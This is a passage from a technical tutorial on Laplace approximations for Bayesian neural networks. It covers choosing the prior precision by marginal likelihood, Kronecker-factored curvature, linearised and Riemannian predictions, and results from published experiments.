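If we hold the trained weights fixed and vary λ, the fit doesn't change. The choice of λ then balances the penalty on large weights, which favours a small λ, against the volume terms, which favour a large one.

MacKay defends choosing a prior after seeing the data, although he reports that it first seemed like cheating to him. He argues that the proper Bayesian procedure averages the posterior over all values of λ, weighting each by its probability given the data. If that probability has a sharp peak, using only the λ at the peak gives nearly the same predictions as the full average.

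### Changing λ without recomputing the curvature

For a deep network, the difficult part of the formula is the determinant of a matrix with d rows and columns. Immer, Bauer and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Marginal Likelihood Estimation for Model Selection in Deep Learning*, made it practical with Kronecker factors. The determinant is the product of the eigenvalues, and KFAC's eigenvalues are products of the small factors' eigenvalues, so

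log det(C + λI) ≈ ∑ log(N·a·g + λ)

where the sum runs over every layer and, within a layer, over every pair of an eigenvalue a of A and an eigenvalue g of G.

A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has 2,000 such eigenvalues and a million pairs. Once we have the eigenvalues, trying another λ takes a million additions and logarithms for this layer, roughly the work of running one input through it. We don't need to keep the eigenvectors to do this.

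Giving each layer its own prior precision adds almost no work. With the weights fixed, each layer's precision appears only in that layer's terms, so optimising the precisions of a 20-layer network splits into 20 separate one-dimensional problems. Immer and colleagues also give the weights and biases of a layer separate precisions, and report reliably optimising about 400 settings for a residual network.

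The formula adds the prior exactly, without damping, because damping would bias the choice towards too large a λ. In the earlier direction with a = 1, g = 0, N = 50,000 and λ = 1, the data provide no information, so the volume terms should be zero. Damping raises the precision from 1 to 225, which lowers the score by ½ ln 225 ≈ 2.7 for each such direction, and raising λ reduces this false penalty. In tests by Immer and colleagues on five combinations of dataset and network, damping reduced accuracy every time, by 0.7 to 5.7 percentage points. For a fully connected network on handwritten digits, it raised the NLL from 0.053 to 0.141.

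### MacKay's condition for the best λ

Setting the derivative of the log marginal likelihood with respect to λ to zero gives a simple condition. With the weights and the curvature held fixed, the derivative is

−½‖ŵ‖² + d/(2λ) − ½ ∑ᵢ 1/(sᵢ + λ)

Multiplying by 2λ, setting the result to zero and using 1 − λ/(sᵢ + λ) = sᵢ/(sᵢ + λ), we get

λ‖ŵ‖² = γ, where γ = ∑ᵢ sᵢ/(sᵢ + λ)

This derivation ignores that λ affects the trained weights and, through them, the curvature. It is exact when the loss is quadratic and an approximation otherwise.

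MacKay calls γ the number of well-determined parameters, also known as the effective number of parameters. Each direction contributes a number between 0 and 1, which is close to 1 if the data constrain the direction much more than the prior does and close to 0 if the prior dominates. Rearranged as 1/λ = ‖ŵ‖²/γ, the condition is an ordinary variance estimate. The prior variance should equal the average squared weight, but with γ as the number of observations instead of d.

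Suppose a network has three directions with curvatures 100, 10 and 0, and its squared weight norm is 2. The condition is

2λ = 100/(100 + λ) + 10/(10 + λ) + 0/(0 + λ)

We can solve it by guessing a λ, calculating the right-hand side, dividing by 2, and repeating with the result. Starting from λ = 1 gives 0.950 and then 0.952, after which the value stops changing. A poor initial guess of 100 reaches the same value, after 0.295, 0.984 and 0.950. At this value, the first direction contributes 0.99 to γ and the second 0.91, for a total of about 1.9.

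The flat direction adds nothing to the effective number of parameters, because the data contain no evidence about the weight in that direction. If training has converged, weight decay has reduced that component of ŵ to zero, so it adds nothing to ‖ŵ‖² either. Counting it as a full parameter would give λ = 3/2. With a million flat directions, counting them all would give λ ≈ 500,000, while MacKay's condition would still give 0.95.

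In *Hyperparameters*, MacKay illustrates the point with noisy measurements of four objects, each with one unknown property. The measurements are 3.2, −3.2, 2.8 and −2.8, the noise variance is 1, and the best λ is 0.124. Adding four unmeasured objects leaves λ at 0.124. He compares this with a rival method that first averages the prior over all values of λ and then finds the most probable parameters. That method counts all eight objects, so adding the unmeasured four raises its effective λ from 0.145 to 79.2 and lowers its estimate for the first object from 2.8 to 0.04.

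Ignoring flat directions is right when estimating the prior variance, but noise along them still accumulates when weights are sampled. A λ that maximises the marginal likelihood may therefore be much too small for running the original network with sampled weights.

The effective number of parameters, γ, also determines how precisely the data fix λ. According to MacKay, the standard error of ln λ is about √(2/γ). With γ = 2,000, this is 0.03, so the data determine λ to within about 3%. In the three-direction example it is 1.0, so any λ between roughly 0.35 and 2.6 is plausible. These figures assume that the model and the Gaussian approximation are right. The condition also depends on ‖ŵ‖², which can change without changing the network's outputs. *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (Pal and Rai, 2026) shows that the chosen λ changes with ‖ŵ‖².

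### Separate precisions for groups of weights

The condition applies separately to any group of weights with its own precision. For layer l it is λₗ‖ŵₗ‖² = γₗ, where γₗ counts only the directions in that layer. A layer gets a larger λₗ when its weights are small and the data determine them well.

MacKay used this method in 1993 to win a competition on predicting a building's energy use from weather data. Many candidate inputs were probably irrelevant, so he gave each input's outgoing weights their own precision. If an input is irrelevant, its precision should become large and hold its weights near zero. In one part of the competition, he optimised 28 of these precisions at once in every network.

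When MacKay continued training the final networks with only three precisions, validation error rose by between 5% and 30%. The separate precisions helped less on the competition's test data, where they reduced the typical error for electricity from 71.2 to 64.7 but increased it for hot water from 0.495 to 0.532. He inferred the precisions from the training data, but he had trouble calculating the marginal likelihood accurately enough to compare whole networks, so he used validation error to rank them.

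### The noise level in regression

With squared error, the variance σ² of the label noise is also unknown. It affects the posterior's width because every curvature is proportional to 1/σ². If the estimate of σ² is too small, the posterior will be too narrow in the steep directions, as it would be if N were too large.

The same procedure sets the noise variance. Differentiating the log marginal likelihood with respect to 1/σ² and setting the result to zero gives

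σ² = (sum of squared residuals) / (N − γ)

The usual estimate of the noise variance divides the sum of squared residuals by the number of measurements, N. But a network with γ well-determined parameters has also fitted part of the noise, so its residuals are too small. Suppose a network fits 100 measurements with squared residuals that sum to 20, and γ is 60. Dividing by N gives a variance of 0.2, while dividing by N − γ, which is 40, gives 0.5. Using the first estimate would make the posterior variance in steep directions 2.5 times too small.

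We can check the result using the two conditions together. When both hold, the squared residuals divided by σ² sum to N − γ, and λ‖ŵ‖² equals γ. Apart from constants, the training loss is half the sum of these two quantities, so it should equal N/2.

Classification has no noise variance, and we can't choose the effective N by maximizing the marginal likelihood instead. Changing N multiplies the log-likelihood by a constant. The probability of a set of labels is at most 1, so its logarithm is at most zero, and the marginal likelihood would be highest when the constant is zero, which ignores the data. When Immer and colleagues trained with cropped and flipped images, they instead followed earlier work and multiplied the log-likelihood by 5 to account for the extra images.

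### Choosing λ after training or during it

For a network that someone else has trained, we can compute the Kronecker factors once and maximise the marginal likelihood over λ with the weights fixed. This takes one pass over the training data and doesn't change the trained network's own predictions. But the weights are no longer the MAP estimate once λ changes.

MacKay's original remedy was to retrain the network with the new λ, choose λ again, and repeat until the weights and λ stop changing. Suppose the network in the three-direction example was first trained with λ = 10, and its curvatures stay fixed. The penalty has shrunk the weights, so the best λ for them is 1.6 instead of 0.95. Retraining with 1.6 leads to 1.01, and further rounds give 0.96 and then 0.95. Stopping after the first choice would leave λ about 70% too high.

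Repeated training is impractical for large networks, so Immer and colleagues update λ during a single training run. Their algorithm works as follows.

1. Give every layer's weights and biases a prior precision of 1.
2. Train for F epochs on the usual loss, with each layer's precision as its weight-decay strength.
3. Pass over the training data to compute the Kronecker factors, and find their eigenvalues.
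4. Take K gradient steps on the log marginal likelihood to update the precisions, reusing the same eigenvalues.
5. Return to step 2 with the new precisions, until training ends.

Saving the network whenever the marginal likelihood reaches a new high also allows early stopping without validation data. The main image experiments used F = 10, K = 100 and 300 epochs per run. With KFAC, training took about twice as long as an ordinary run, which is enough time for a grid search over only two settings.

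On a small regression problem, the algorithm reached the same λ from three starting values between 0.001 and 100. A grid search confirmed that this value had the highest marginal likelihood, and it also had the lowest test NLL.

However, the Laplace formula assumes that the weights are at a minimum of the loss, and in the middle of training they are not. A more careful expansion has an extra term, ½ hᵀ(C + λI)⁻¹h, where h is the gradient of the loss. Immer and colleagues tried including this term but got worse results, so they left it out.

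*Online Laplace Model Selection Revisited* (Lin, Antorán and Hernández-Lobato, 2023) explains why omitting the extra term may be reasonable. With the term included, the formula is the exact marginal likelihood of a linear model, the network's first-order expansion around its current weights. The term is never negative, so omitting it gives a lower bound on that marginal likelihood. As the weights approach a minimum, the gradient goes to zero and the bound becomes exact. So if training reaches a point where both the weights and λ stop changing, it has reached the same kind of solution as MacKay's repeated training. The argument doesn't guarantee that training will reach such a point.

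Lin and colleagues tested this on five small regression datasets, using networks with one hidden layer of 50 units. The weights came close to the optimum of the linear model when the settings were updated during training, but not when they were fixed. Networks trained with updates had the best or nearly the best test log-likelihood on every dataset, while networks with λ chosen after training were competitive on only one. Most of the improvement came from more accurate predictions, so the results are stronger evidence for a better weight penalty than for a better posterior width. They also found that the marginal likelihood peaked very early in training, well before the test error reached its lowest point, which is a reason to be cautious about using it for early stopping.

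### Results against validation search

Immer and colleagues compared their method with published results on eight regression datasets, for which other researchers had tuned the settings by grid search on 10% of the training data. When they used KFAC for the marginal likelihood and predicted with the trained network alone, their test NLL was lower than the tuned network's on all eight datasets, though by only 0.01 on one. Compared with a Laplace posterior tuned on validation data, the KFAC version had a lower test NLL on four datasets and a higher one on the other four.

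The table shows their results for image classifiers. The baseline is a network whose λ came from validation search in the first five rows, and a published training recipe for the residual network. The last column gives the results when the marginal likelihood is calculated with the diagonal of the empirical Fisher instead of KFAC.

| Dataset | Network | Accuracy, baseline | Accuracy, KFAC | NLL, baseline | NLL, KFAC | NLL, diagonal |
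|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Fully connected | 98.2% | 98.4% | 0.061 | 0.053 | 0.095 |
| Handwritten digits | Convolutional | 99.4% | 99.5% | 0.017 | 0.016 | 0.019 |
| FashionMNIST | Fully connected | 88.1% | 89.8% | 0.347 | 0.305 | 0.400 |
| FashionMNIST | Convolutional | 91.4% | 92.1% | 0.258 | 0.233 | 0.233 |
| CIFAR-10 | Convolutional | 77.4% | 80.5% | 0.680 | 0.644 | 0.600 |
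| CIFAR-10 | Residual | 83.7% | 86.1% | 1.060 | 0.595 | 0.464 |

KFAC improved on the baseline in every row. The gain was largest for the residual network, but that comparison used no data augmentation, and the baseline was badly overfitted. Most of the advantage disappeared with augmentation, where the baseline had 91.4% accuracy and an NLL of 0.58, and KFAC had 91.3% and 0.54. The method was also more flexible than the validation search because it gave every layer its own precision, so part of the improvement may come from this flexibility and not from using the marginal likelihood as the criterion.

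On CIFAR-10, the cruder diagonal approximation gave a better NLL than KFAC. One possible reason is that a diagonal matrix overstates how many directions the data determine. Suppose the curvature matrix for two weights has eigenvalues 10 and 0, and the steep direction lies halfway between the two weight axes. Both diagonal entries are then 5. With λ = 1, the effective number of parameters is 10/11 ≈ 0.9, but the diagonal gives 5/6 + 5/6 ≈ 1.7. The diagonal version therefore chooses a larger λ for the same weights. This stronger penalty may have reduced overfitting, in which case the better NLL came from an error in the marginal likelihood.

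How KFAC treats convolutions also matters. *Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature for Modern Neural Network Architectures* compared the two KFAC versions for shared weights on a wide residual network and CIFAR-10, updating one precision per layer every five epochs.

In this 2023 comparison, the version that treats each position as a separate example had an NLL of 0.42 without data augmentation. The version that averages inputs and sums gradients across positions had an NLL of 0.70 but took half the time. With augmentation, the figures were 0.24 and 0.35. Both versions used the same network and criterion, so the difference came from the curvature approximation alone.

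Most of these experiments test λ as a training penalty, because a better λ during training improves the network itself. To see whether it also gives a suitable posterior width, we need to compare the trained network's predictions with predictions averaged over the posterior. Immer and colleagues made this comparison on eight small classification datasets, averaging over the linearised network (its first-order expansion around the trained weights). With KFAC, averaging left the NLL unchanged on one dataset, raised it slightly on six, and raised it from 0.16 to 0.30 on a set of handwritten digits.

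The marginal likelihood may not be the only cause. On the same digits, a Laplace posterior tuned on validation data had an NLL of 0.26, compared with 0.08 for a tuned network without averaging. In both cases one λ had to set both the training penalty and the posterior's width. Still, these results are no evidence that the width with the highest marginal likelihood improves predictions on familiar inputs.

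### Choosing architectures and invariances

The marginal likelihood can also compare models that differ in more than λ. A larger network may fit the data better, but the volume terms lower its score for every additional direction that the data determine. Directions that the data do not determine leave the score unchanged, so a larger network need not score worse. Without augmentation, increasing a residual network from 268,000 to 1.7 million weights lowered the log marginal likelihood per example only from −0.88 to −0.94.

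Immer and colleagues trained around 40 networks on each of three datasets and ranked them by marginal likelihood, using the diagonal approximation. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the rank correlation with test accuracy was 0.97. On FashionMNIST it was 0.69, because the marginal likelihood was often higher for a much smaller network than for a slightly more accurate one. The network with the highest marginal likelihood had 2,296 weights and an accuracy of 89.8%, while the most accurate network had 1.6 million weights and reached 93.4%. MacKay reported in 1992 that the marginal likelihood correlates well with generalisation for models that suit the problem.

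We can also use the marginal likelihood to learn which changes to an input should not affect the prediction. Training loss can't identify these changes, because requiring the same output for rotated images, for example, restricts the network and so never improves its fit. The marginal likelihood can be higher for the restricted model, because that model spreads its probability over fewer possible datasets.

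Immer, van der Ouderaa and colleagues average the network's outputs over random shifts, rotations and other distortions of each image, and adjust the range of each distortion by gradient ascent on a KFAC marginal likelihood. On versions of the handwritten digits with known distortions, the method recovered their kinds and amounts. On CIFAR-10, it raised a wide residual network's accuracy from 85.2% to 92.0%. When the training images had random rotations, a residual network with the learned invariance needed a tenth of the data to match the accuracy of one without it.

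This approach also avoids the ambiguity that augmentation creates for N. Each original image contributes one averaged output and one likelihood term, however many distorted copies go into the average, so no correction like the factor of 5 is needed. Computation grows in proportion to the number of copies. Diagonal approximations, which were good enough for choosing weight penalties, gave worse results here.

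Prior precisions can also select parts of a network. *Learning Layer-wise Equivariances Automatically using Gradients* (2023) gives each layer a convolutional path and a fully connected path, each with its own precision. A very high precision effectively switches a path off by holding its weights near zero. The learned precisions favoured the convolutional path in most layers, but not in one near the end of the network. *Shaving Weights with Occam's Razor* (2024) uses the marginal likelihood to make networks sparse, with both diagonal and KFAC approximations.

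## Third view: change how predictions are made

Validation search and the marginal likelihood are both ways to find a better width without changing the prediction method. On the third view, that method causes much of the sensitivity. The Gaussian's covariance describes a linearised version of the network, but weight sampling uses the sampled weights in the original, nonlinear network. The original network can make terrible predictions with weights that give sensible predictions in the linearised one. The remedy is to predict with the linearised network too, using the same posterior.

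*Riemannian Laplace approximations for Bayesian neural networks* (Bergamin, Moreno-Muñoz and colleagues, 2023) traces this idea to MacKay's 1992 thesis. Other researchers revived it for regression in 2019. In their 2021 paper on local linearisation, Immer and colleagues extended it to classification and explained why the posterior requires it.

### The model that the GGN describes

The linearised network is the first-order expansion of the original around the trained weights:

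f_lin(x, w) = f(x, ŵ) + J(x)(w − ŵ)

J(x) contains the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights at ŵ. The function is linear in the weights but as nonlinear in the input x as the original network.

The Hessian of the data term has two parts, and the GGN omits the one containing the network's second derivatives. The other part, ∑ₙ JₙᵀMₙJₙ, is the same for the original and linearised networks because they have the same outputs and first derivatives at ŵ. Since the linearised network's second derivatives are zero, the GGN, which approximates the Hessian of the original network's data term, is exact for the linearised network under the same likelihood.

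Both losses have the same gradient at ŵ, so if training has reached a minimum of the original loss, ŵ also minimises the linearised loss. With squared error, the linearised loss is exactly quadratic, so the Gaussian is the linearised network's true posterior. With cross-entropy, the Gaussian is still an approximation, but the linearised loss is convex and has only one minimum.

Immer and colleagues conclude that the posterior itself does not cause the poor predictions of weight sampling. Their argument shows that linearised prediction is consistent with the GGN posterior, but not that it is accurate. Someone who wants the original network's uncertainty can object that linearising adds another approximation, which is reliable only near ŵ. Kronecker factoring also makes the consistency inexact, since KFAC only approximates the GGN.

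### A Gaussian over outputs

Under the posterior, w − ŵ is Gaussian with mean zero and covariance Σ = (C + λI)⁻¹. The linearised output is a constant plus a matrix times this vector, so it is Gaussian too:

f_lin(x, w) ~ N( f(x, ŵ), J(x) Σ J(x)ᵀ )

For a ten-class network, the covariance is a 10 × 10 matrix. The mean is the trained network's output, regardless of how wide the posterior is. In regression, adding the noise variance σ² to the output covariance gives the predictive covariance.

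Weight sampling has no such guarantee. To second order, noise in the weights shifts the original network's average output by half the trace of ∇²f Σ, and this shift grows with the posterior's width. The table shows the difference for the earlier network w₂w₁x, giving the mean and standard deviation of the output at x = 1 as λ varies. Both trained weights are held fixed at 1, the squared inputs sum to 24 and the noise variance is 1.

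| λ | Mean, weight sampling | SD, weight sampling | Mean, linearised | SD, linearised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 0.96 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.74 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | −3.99 | 7.07 | 1 | 0.20 |

The two methods agree when the posterior is narrow. As λ falls, weight sampling breaks down, while the linearised prediction hardly changes. Raising one weight and lowering the other by the same amount has no first-order effect on the output, so the huge variance in that direction does not contribute to J(x) Σ J(x)ᵀ.

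Linearising also helped in the classification example with the logit 5 tanh(wx + b). Weight sampling had produced a second group of networks that confidently predicted the wrong label at x = 3. Linearised prediction removed that group and brought the averaged predictions close to those of the true posterior. However, the linearised network can still produce outputs that the original cannot, such as logits above 5 or below −5.

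### From logits to class probabilities

For classification, we still have to average the softmax or sigmoid over the Gaussian logits, which we can do by sampling them. Once the output covariance is known, we can draw thousands of samples, because drawing ten logits takes almost no computation compared with drawing millions of weights.

With two classes, the *probit* formula avoids sampling. Its name comes from the probit function, the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function Φ. The derivation has three steps.

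1. Replace sigmoid(z) by Φ(kz) with k = √(π/8), which gives the two curves the same slope at zero.
2. Average Φ(kz) over a logit z with mean m and variance v. Φ(kz) is the probability that an independent standard normal variable is less than kz. The difference between that variable and kz is normal with mean −km and variance 1 + k²v, so the average is exactly Φ(km/√(1 + k²v)).
3. Change Φ back to the sigmoid, which gives sigmoid(m/√(1 + πv/8)).

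This is the approximation used earlier to show how averaging lowers confidence. It is quite accurate. For a logit with mean 3 and standard deviation 3, it gives 0.804, while numerical integration gives 0.806. Since the linearised logit is centred on the trained network's logit, averaging can't change which of two classes is more probable.

A common extension to several classes divides each logit by √(1 + πv/8), where v is that logit's variance, and then applies the softmax. This ignores correlations between logits, which can make the probabilities wrong. Suppose two logits have means of 3 and 0, both have a variance of 9, and the same noise moves both. Their difference is always 3, so the true average probability of the first class is 0.95, but the extended formula gives 0.80. Sampling the logits jointly, using their full covariance, avoids this error.

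### Computing the variance for a large network

The Jacobian J(x) has one entry for every pair of an output and a weight. For a network with 10 million weights and ten classes, that is 100 million numbers per input, which take up 400 megabytes, or 40 gigabytes with 1,000 classes. Computing the Jacobian generally takes one backward pass per output. Immer and colleagues consider this feasible for one input at a time, but storing the Jacobians of a whole training set is usually impractical.

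Kronecker factors can make the calculation much shorter. In a fully connected layer with input a, the derivatives of output k with respect to the weights form the vector a ⊗ gₖ, where gₖ is the gradient of that output at the layer's pre-activations s. Write Ã and G̃ for the inverses of the two damped factors. The layer's contribution to the covariance between outputs k and l is then

(aᵀ Ã a)(gₖᵀ G̃ gₗ)

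For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs in a ten-class network, this takes about 11 million multiplications per test input. Drawing the layer's weights once takes two billion multiplications, but the same draw can be reused for the entire test set. The exact prior and convolutional layers both require more computation, because with the exact prior the contribution becomes a sum over all pairs of eigenvalues, and in a convolution the derivatives are a sum over positions.

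We can also draw a weight change δ and compute J(x)δ by automatic differentiation, without forming the Jacobian. Bergamin and colleagues do this in their linearised experiments. Each product takes only a small multiple of the computation of a forward pass, but we need a separate product for every combination of sample and input.

Many practitioners avoid the problem by treating only the last layer as uncertain. The logits are linear in that layer's weights, so weight sampling and linearised prediction give the same predictions. According to the survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), most practical Laplace methods do this. *Tubular Riemannian Laplace Approximations for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) uses last-layer Kronecker factors for its linearised baselines on CIFAR because the full curvature matrix would be too large.

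The linear model allows exact posterior sampling for the whole network without Kronecker factors. Javier Antorán and colleagues developed this approach for linearised networks in 2022. With squared error and noise of variance 1, the procedure is as follows.

1. Draw a random weight vector u from the prior, and a standard normal noise value εₙ for every training output.
2. Find the vector z that minimises ½∑ₙ‖εₙ − Jₙz‖² + (λ/2)‖z − u‖².
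3. Use z as a sample of w − ŵ.

The solution is z = (C + λI)⁻¹(∑ₙ Jₙᵀεₙ + λu), and its covariance is exactly (C + λI)⁻¹. In the one-weight model with 24 measurements and λ = 1, z is the sum of 25 standard normal values divided by 25, so its variance is 0.04, which matches (C + λI)⁻¹ = 1/25. Stochastic gradient descent can find z without storing any large matrix, but each sample requires fitting a linear model with as many weights as the network.

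Immer and colleagues use the fact that a linear model with a Gaussian prior is equivalent to a Gaussian process. This lets them work with a matrix that has one row per training example instead of one per weight. To keep that matrix small, they use at most 3,200 training examples. Leaving out the other examples would make the variance too large, so they multiply λ by roughly the ratio of the full training set's size to the subset's.

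### Linearising and damping in experiments

In their main test, Immer and colleagues used KFAC posteriors for six combinations of dataset and network, and tuned λ separately for each prediction method. The table gives the test NLL. "Exact" and "damped" refer to how the KFAC posterior includes the prior. The linearised predictions use the exact form.

| Dataset | Network | Trained network | Sampling, exact | Sampling, damped | Linearised |
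|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Fully connected | 0.061 | 0.576 | 0.304 | 0.054 |
| Handwritten digits | Convolutional | 0.017 | 1.176 | 0.055 | 0.017 |
| FashionMNIST | Fully connected | 0.347 | 0.842 | 0.518 | 0.340 |
| FashionMNIST | Convolutional | 0.258 | 0.942 | 0.265 | 0.244 |
| CIFAR-10 | Convolutional, with fully connected layers | 0.680 | 1.274 | 0.661 | 0.679 |
| CIFAR-10 | Fully convolutional | 0.605 | 2.114 | 0.588 | 0.601 |

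With the exact prior, predictions from weight sampling were far worse than the trained network's in every row of the table. Linearising the network under the same kind of posterior removed the problem. For the fully convolutional network, accuracy rose from 21.7% to 81.4%.

Damping had hidden this failure in earlier work by narrowing the posterior. How well damping works depends on the network. For the convolutional networks on FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, damped sampling did about as well as the trained network or slightly better. For the fully connected network on handwritten digits, its accuracy was only 93.1%, compared with 98.2% for the trained network and 98.4% for linearised prediction.

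Damped sampling had the lowest NLL in both CIFAR-10 rows, so it is not always inferior. When Immer and colleagues used linearised prediction instead, the damped and exact posteriors differed in NLL by at most 0.003 in all six cases, so the extra narrowing from damping hardly matters on familiar data with this method.

The gains over the trained network were small, at most 0.014 in NLL. Averaging had almost no effect in the fifth row, where accuracy, NLL, ECE and outlier detection were practically the same as the trained network's. Some of the improvement elsewhere may come from choosing a different λ, and therefore a different trained network, for each method. The benefit was clearer on unfamiliar inputs. For the fully convolutional network, the chance that a photograph of a house number got a less certain prediction than a CIFAR-10 image rose from 79.2% to 84.3%.

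Linearising preserves the mean but doesn't correct a poor covariance. With a diagonal posterior, the linearised predictions of the same network had an accuracy of 80.3% but an NLL of 0.968 and an ECE of 0.348. The Gaussian process version, which uses no Kronecker factors, had an NLL of 0.555 and an ECE of 0.017, compared with 0.601 and 0.084 for linearised KFAC. Immer and colleagues attribute its better calibration to the full covariance. On FashionMNIST, though, linearised KFAC had a slightly lower NLL than the Gaussian process for the convolutional network and a slightly higher one for the fully connected network.

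The full GGN was feasible on eight small classification datasets. Linearised prediction had a lower NLL than weight sampling on all eight, but a lower NLL than the trained network on only three. The worst case was a set of handwritten digits, where the trained network had an NLL of 0.094, linearised prediction 0.250 and weight sampling 0.875. Replacing the linearised network's Laplace posterior with a Gaussian fitted by variational inference reduced 0.250 to 0.150. A mismatch between models can't explain the remaining gap to the trained network, since the posterior and the predictions now both belong to the linearised network.

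### Weight changes that leave the function unchanged

Roy, Miani and colleagues (2024), in *Reparameterization invariance in approximate Bayesian inference*, explain why a further approximation improves the predictions by studying changes to the weights that leave the network's function unchanged, such as rescaling the weights on either side of a ReLU unit. More generally, they consider all continuous weight changes that leave the predictions on the training inputs unchanged.

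In the linearised network, these are the changes δ with Jₙδ = 0 for every training example. They form the null space of the GGN, where the curvature is zero and the posterior variance is 1/λ. We can split any sample into two parts,

w = ŵ + δ_null + δ_fit

where δ_null is in the null space and δ_fit is perpendicular to it. On the training data, the linearised predictions depend only on δ_fit, so δ_null can be enormous without harming the fit. In the original network, the straight step δ_null leaves the curved set of weights with unchanged predictions, as in the w₂w₁x example. The resulting variation in the predictions comes entirely from the prior.

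If this account is right, weight sampling should do better when the null space is smaller. Roy and colleagues tested this by adding training data while keeping the number of weights fixed, and the underfitting became less severe. The test isn't decisive, because more data also narrows the posterior in the directions already constrained.

They also propose a way to sample weights to use in the original network. The method starts from the trained weights, takes a small random step whose covariance depends on the local GGN, recomputes the GGN at the new weights, and repeats, so the path can follow the curved sets. Taking a single large step and predicting with the linearised network gives the ordinary linearised prediction. They tested a version called Laplace diffusion, which moves only in directions with non-zero curvature and so leaves out the null space.

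On handwritten digits, with a convolutional network of 44,000 weights, the diffusion was 98.7% accurate, compared with 92.6% for linearised prediction and 14.6% for weight sampling. On CIFAR-10, with a residual network of 270,000 weights, the figures were 90.5%, 86.3% and 71.7%. Each comparison used the same λ for all three methods. On CIFAR-10, λ had to be large because weight sampling gave meaningless results at smaller values. The results support the explanation of the failure, but they don't show how the methods compare when each uses its own best λ.

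The theory needs the exact null space of the GGN, which makes it hard to apply to KFAC. In the earlier example with two constrained and two free weights, KFAC gave all four the same curvature, leaving no null space. Roy and colleagues say it is unclear whether such approximations belong in their framework.

### Where linearised predictions still depend on λ

The null space contains parameter changes that have no first-order effect on the *training* predictions. The Jacobian at a new input may have a component in the null space, and that component adds variance in proportion to 1/λ.

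Suppose the squared derivatives of a logit sum to 1,000 for a familiar input, all in directions with curvature 10,000. The logit's variance is then about 0.1, whether λ is 1 or 100. For an unfamiliar input with the same sum, suppose 990 is in those directions and the other 10, or 1%, is in flat ones. The variance is then 10.1 with λ = 1 but only 0.2 with λ = 100. If the trained network's logit is 3 for both inputs, its confidence is 0.95. Averaging over the posterior leaves confidence on the familiar input at 0.95 for either λ. On the unfamiliar input, confidence falls to 0.79 with λ = 1 but stays at 0.95 with λ = 100.

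Immer and colleagues found that linearised prediction beat weight sampling on small classification datasets at every λ they tried. Linearised prediction makes a poor choice of λ less harmful, but λ must still be chosen. Pal and Rai, who also use linearised prediction, choose it by marginal likelihood.

### Bending the samples to follow the loss

Bergamin and colleagues keep the original network and change the path from the trained weights to each sample. An ordinary Laplace approximation reaches a sample by moving in a straight line through weight space. Their method, Riemannian Laplace, starts in the same direction but follows the surface formed by treating the training loss as height above that space.

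The walk follows a geodesic, the curved-surface equivalent of a straight line. If c(t) is the position at time t, it satisfies

c″ = −∇L(c) · (c′ᵀ H(c) c′) / (1 + ‖∇L(c)‖²)

where c′ and c″ are the velocity and acceleration, and ∇L and H are the gradient and Hessian of the training loss at the current position. The walk starts at c(0) = ŵ with velocity v, drawn from the ordinary Laplace Gaussian, and the sampled weights are c(1). If the right-hand side were zero, the result would be ŵ + v, the usual sample. When the loss curves upwards along the path, the acceleration points downhill and turns the walk back towards lower loss. In the network w₂w₁x, a path that starts along the flat direction bends towards the curve w₁w₂ = 1.

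The geometry also limits how badly a sample can fit. A geodesic has constant speed, so if ŵ is at a minimum, the walk's length on the surface equals the length of v, and the height can't rise by more than that. With a million flat directions and λ = 10, v has a length of about 316, so the total training loss rises by at most 316, or 0.006 per example over 50,000 examples. With λ = 0.1 the limit is 0.06 per example. Ordinary samples have no such limit. The bound covers only the training data, so λ can still affect predictions elsewhere.

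Bergamin and colleagues compared posteriors with and without post-training tuning of λ by marginal likelihood. The table shows their test NLL on six small datasets. The networks had one hidden layer of 50 units, and each prediction used 30 samples.

| Dataset | Trained network | Linearised, tuned | Linearised, untuned | Riemannian, tuned | Riemannian, untuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | 0.98 | 0.88 | 1.20 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
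| Glass | 2.08 | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.05 | 0.98 |
| Ionosphere | 1.03 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| Waveform | 1.08 | 0.64 | 0.96 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Australian | 1.31 | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Breast cancer | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.20 |

Without tuning, the linearised predictions got worse on all six datasets, while the Riemannian predictions changed by less than 0.1 on each and improved on four. This is good evidence that the Riemannian predictions are less sensitive to the prior, at least for small networks and familiar data.

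The table probably makes linearised prediction look worse than it is. On the vehicle data, its accuracy without tuning was 44.9%, compared with 79.5% for the trained network, even though the linearised logits are centred on the trained network's. Thirty samples may have been too few. In a two-class problem, if a logit has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 10, the average over 30 samples picks the wrong class about a third of the time, while the probit formula never does. The trained networks were also badly overconfident, which left a lot of room for improvement.

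The Riemannian posterior sometimes also improved accuracy, for example from 79.9% to 83.3% for a small convolutional network trained on 5,000 FashionMNIST images. This may be because training had stopped short of a minimum and the walks kept lowering the loss. If so, some of the benefit came from extra optimisation rather than from representing uncertainty.

The method is still somewhat sensitive to λ. Bergamin and colleagues report that it also performs poorly when the Hessian is extremely degenerate, because the initial velocities become huge. When they left λ untuned for networks trained on FashionMNIST, the method lost its advantage in detecting unfamiliar images.

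The main obstacle is computation. Each evaluation of the differential equation needs a gradient and a Hessian–vector product over the whole training set, and larger networks need more solver steps. If a solver uses 50 evaluations per sample, 30 samples require 1,500 such passes, more than a typical training run. Using a random fifth of the data for each sample reduced the work but gave a higher NLL than the full data on both image datasets. The theory also requires a smooth loss surface, so the experiments used tanh activations instead of ReLU. *Reducing Memorisation in Generative Models via Riemannian Bayesian Inference* (2026) later extended the idea beyond classifiers by constructing a Riemannian Laplace posterior for generative models.

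### Approximating the predictive distribution directly

Instead of deriving predictions from a Gaussian over the weights, Rodemann, Marquard and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Supervised Laplace Approximation for Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification*, approximate the predictive density itself. By the rules of probability, the density of a label y at a new input x is a ratio of two marginal likelihoods:

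p(y | x, D) = p(D and y) / p(D)

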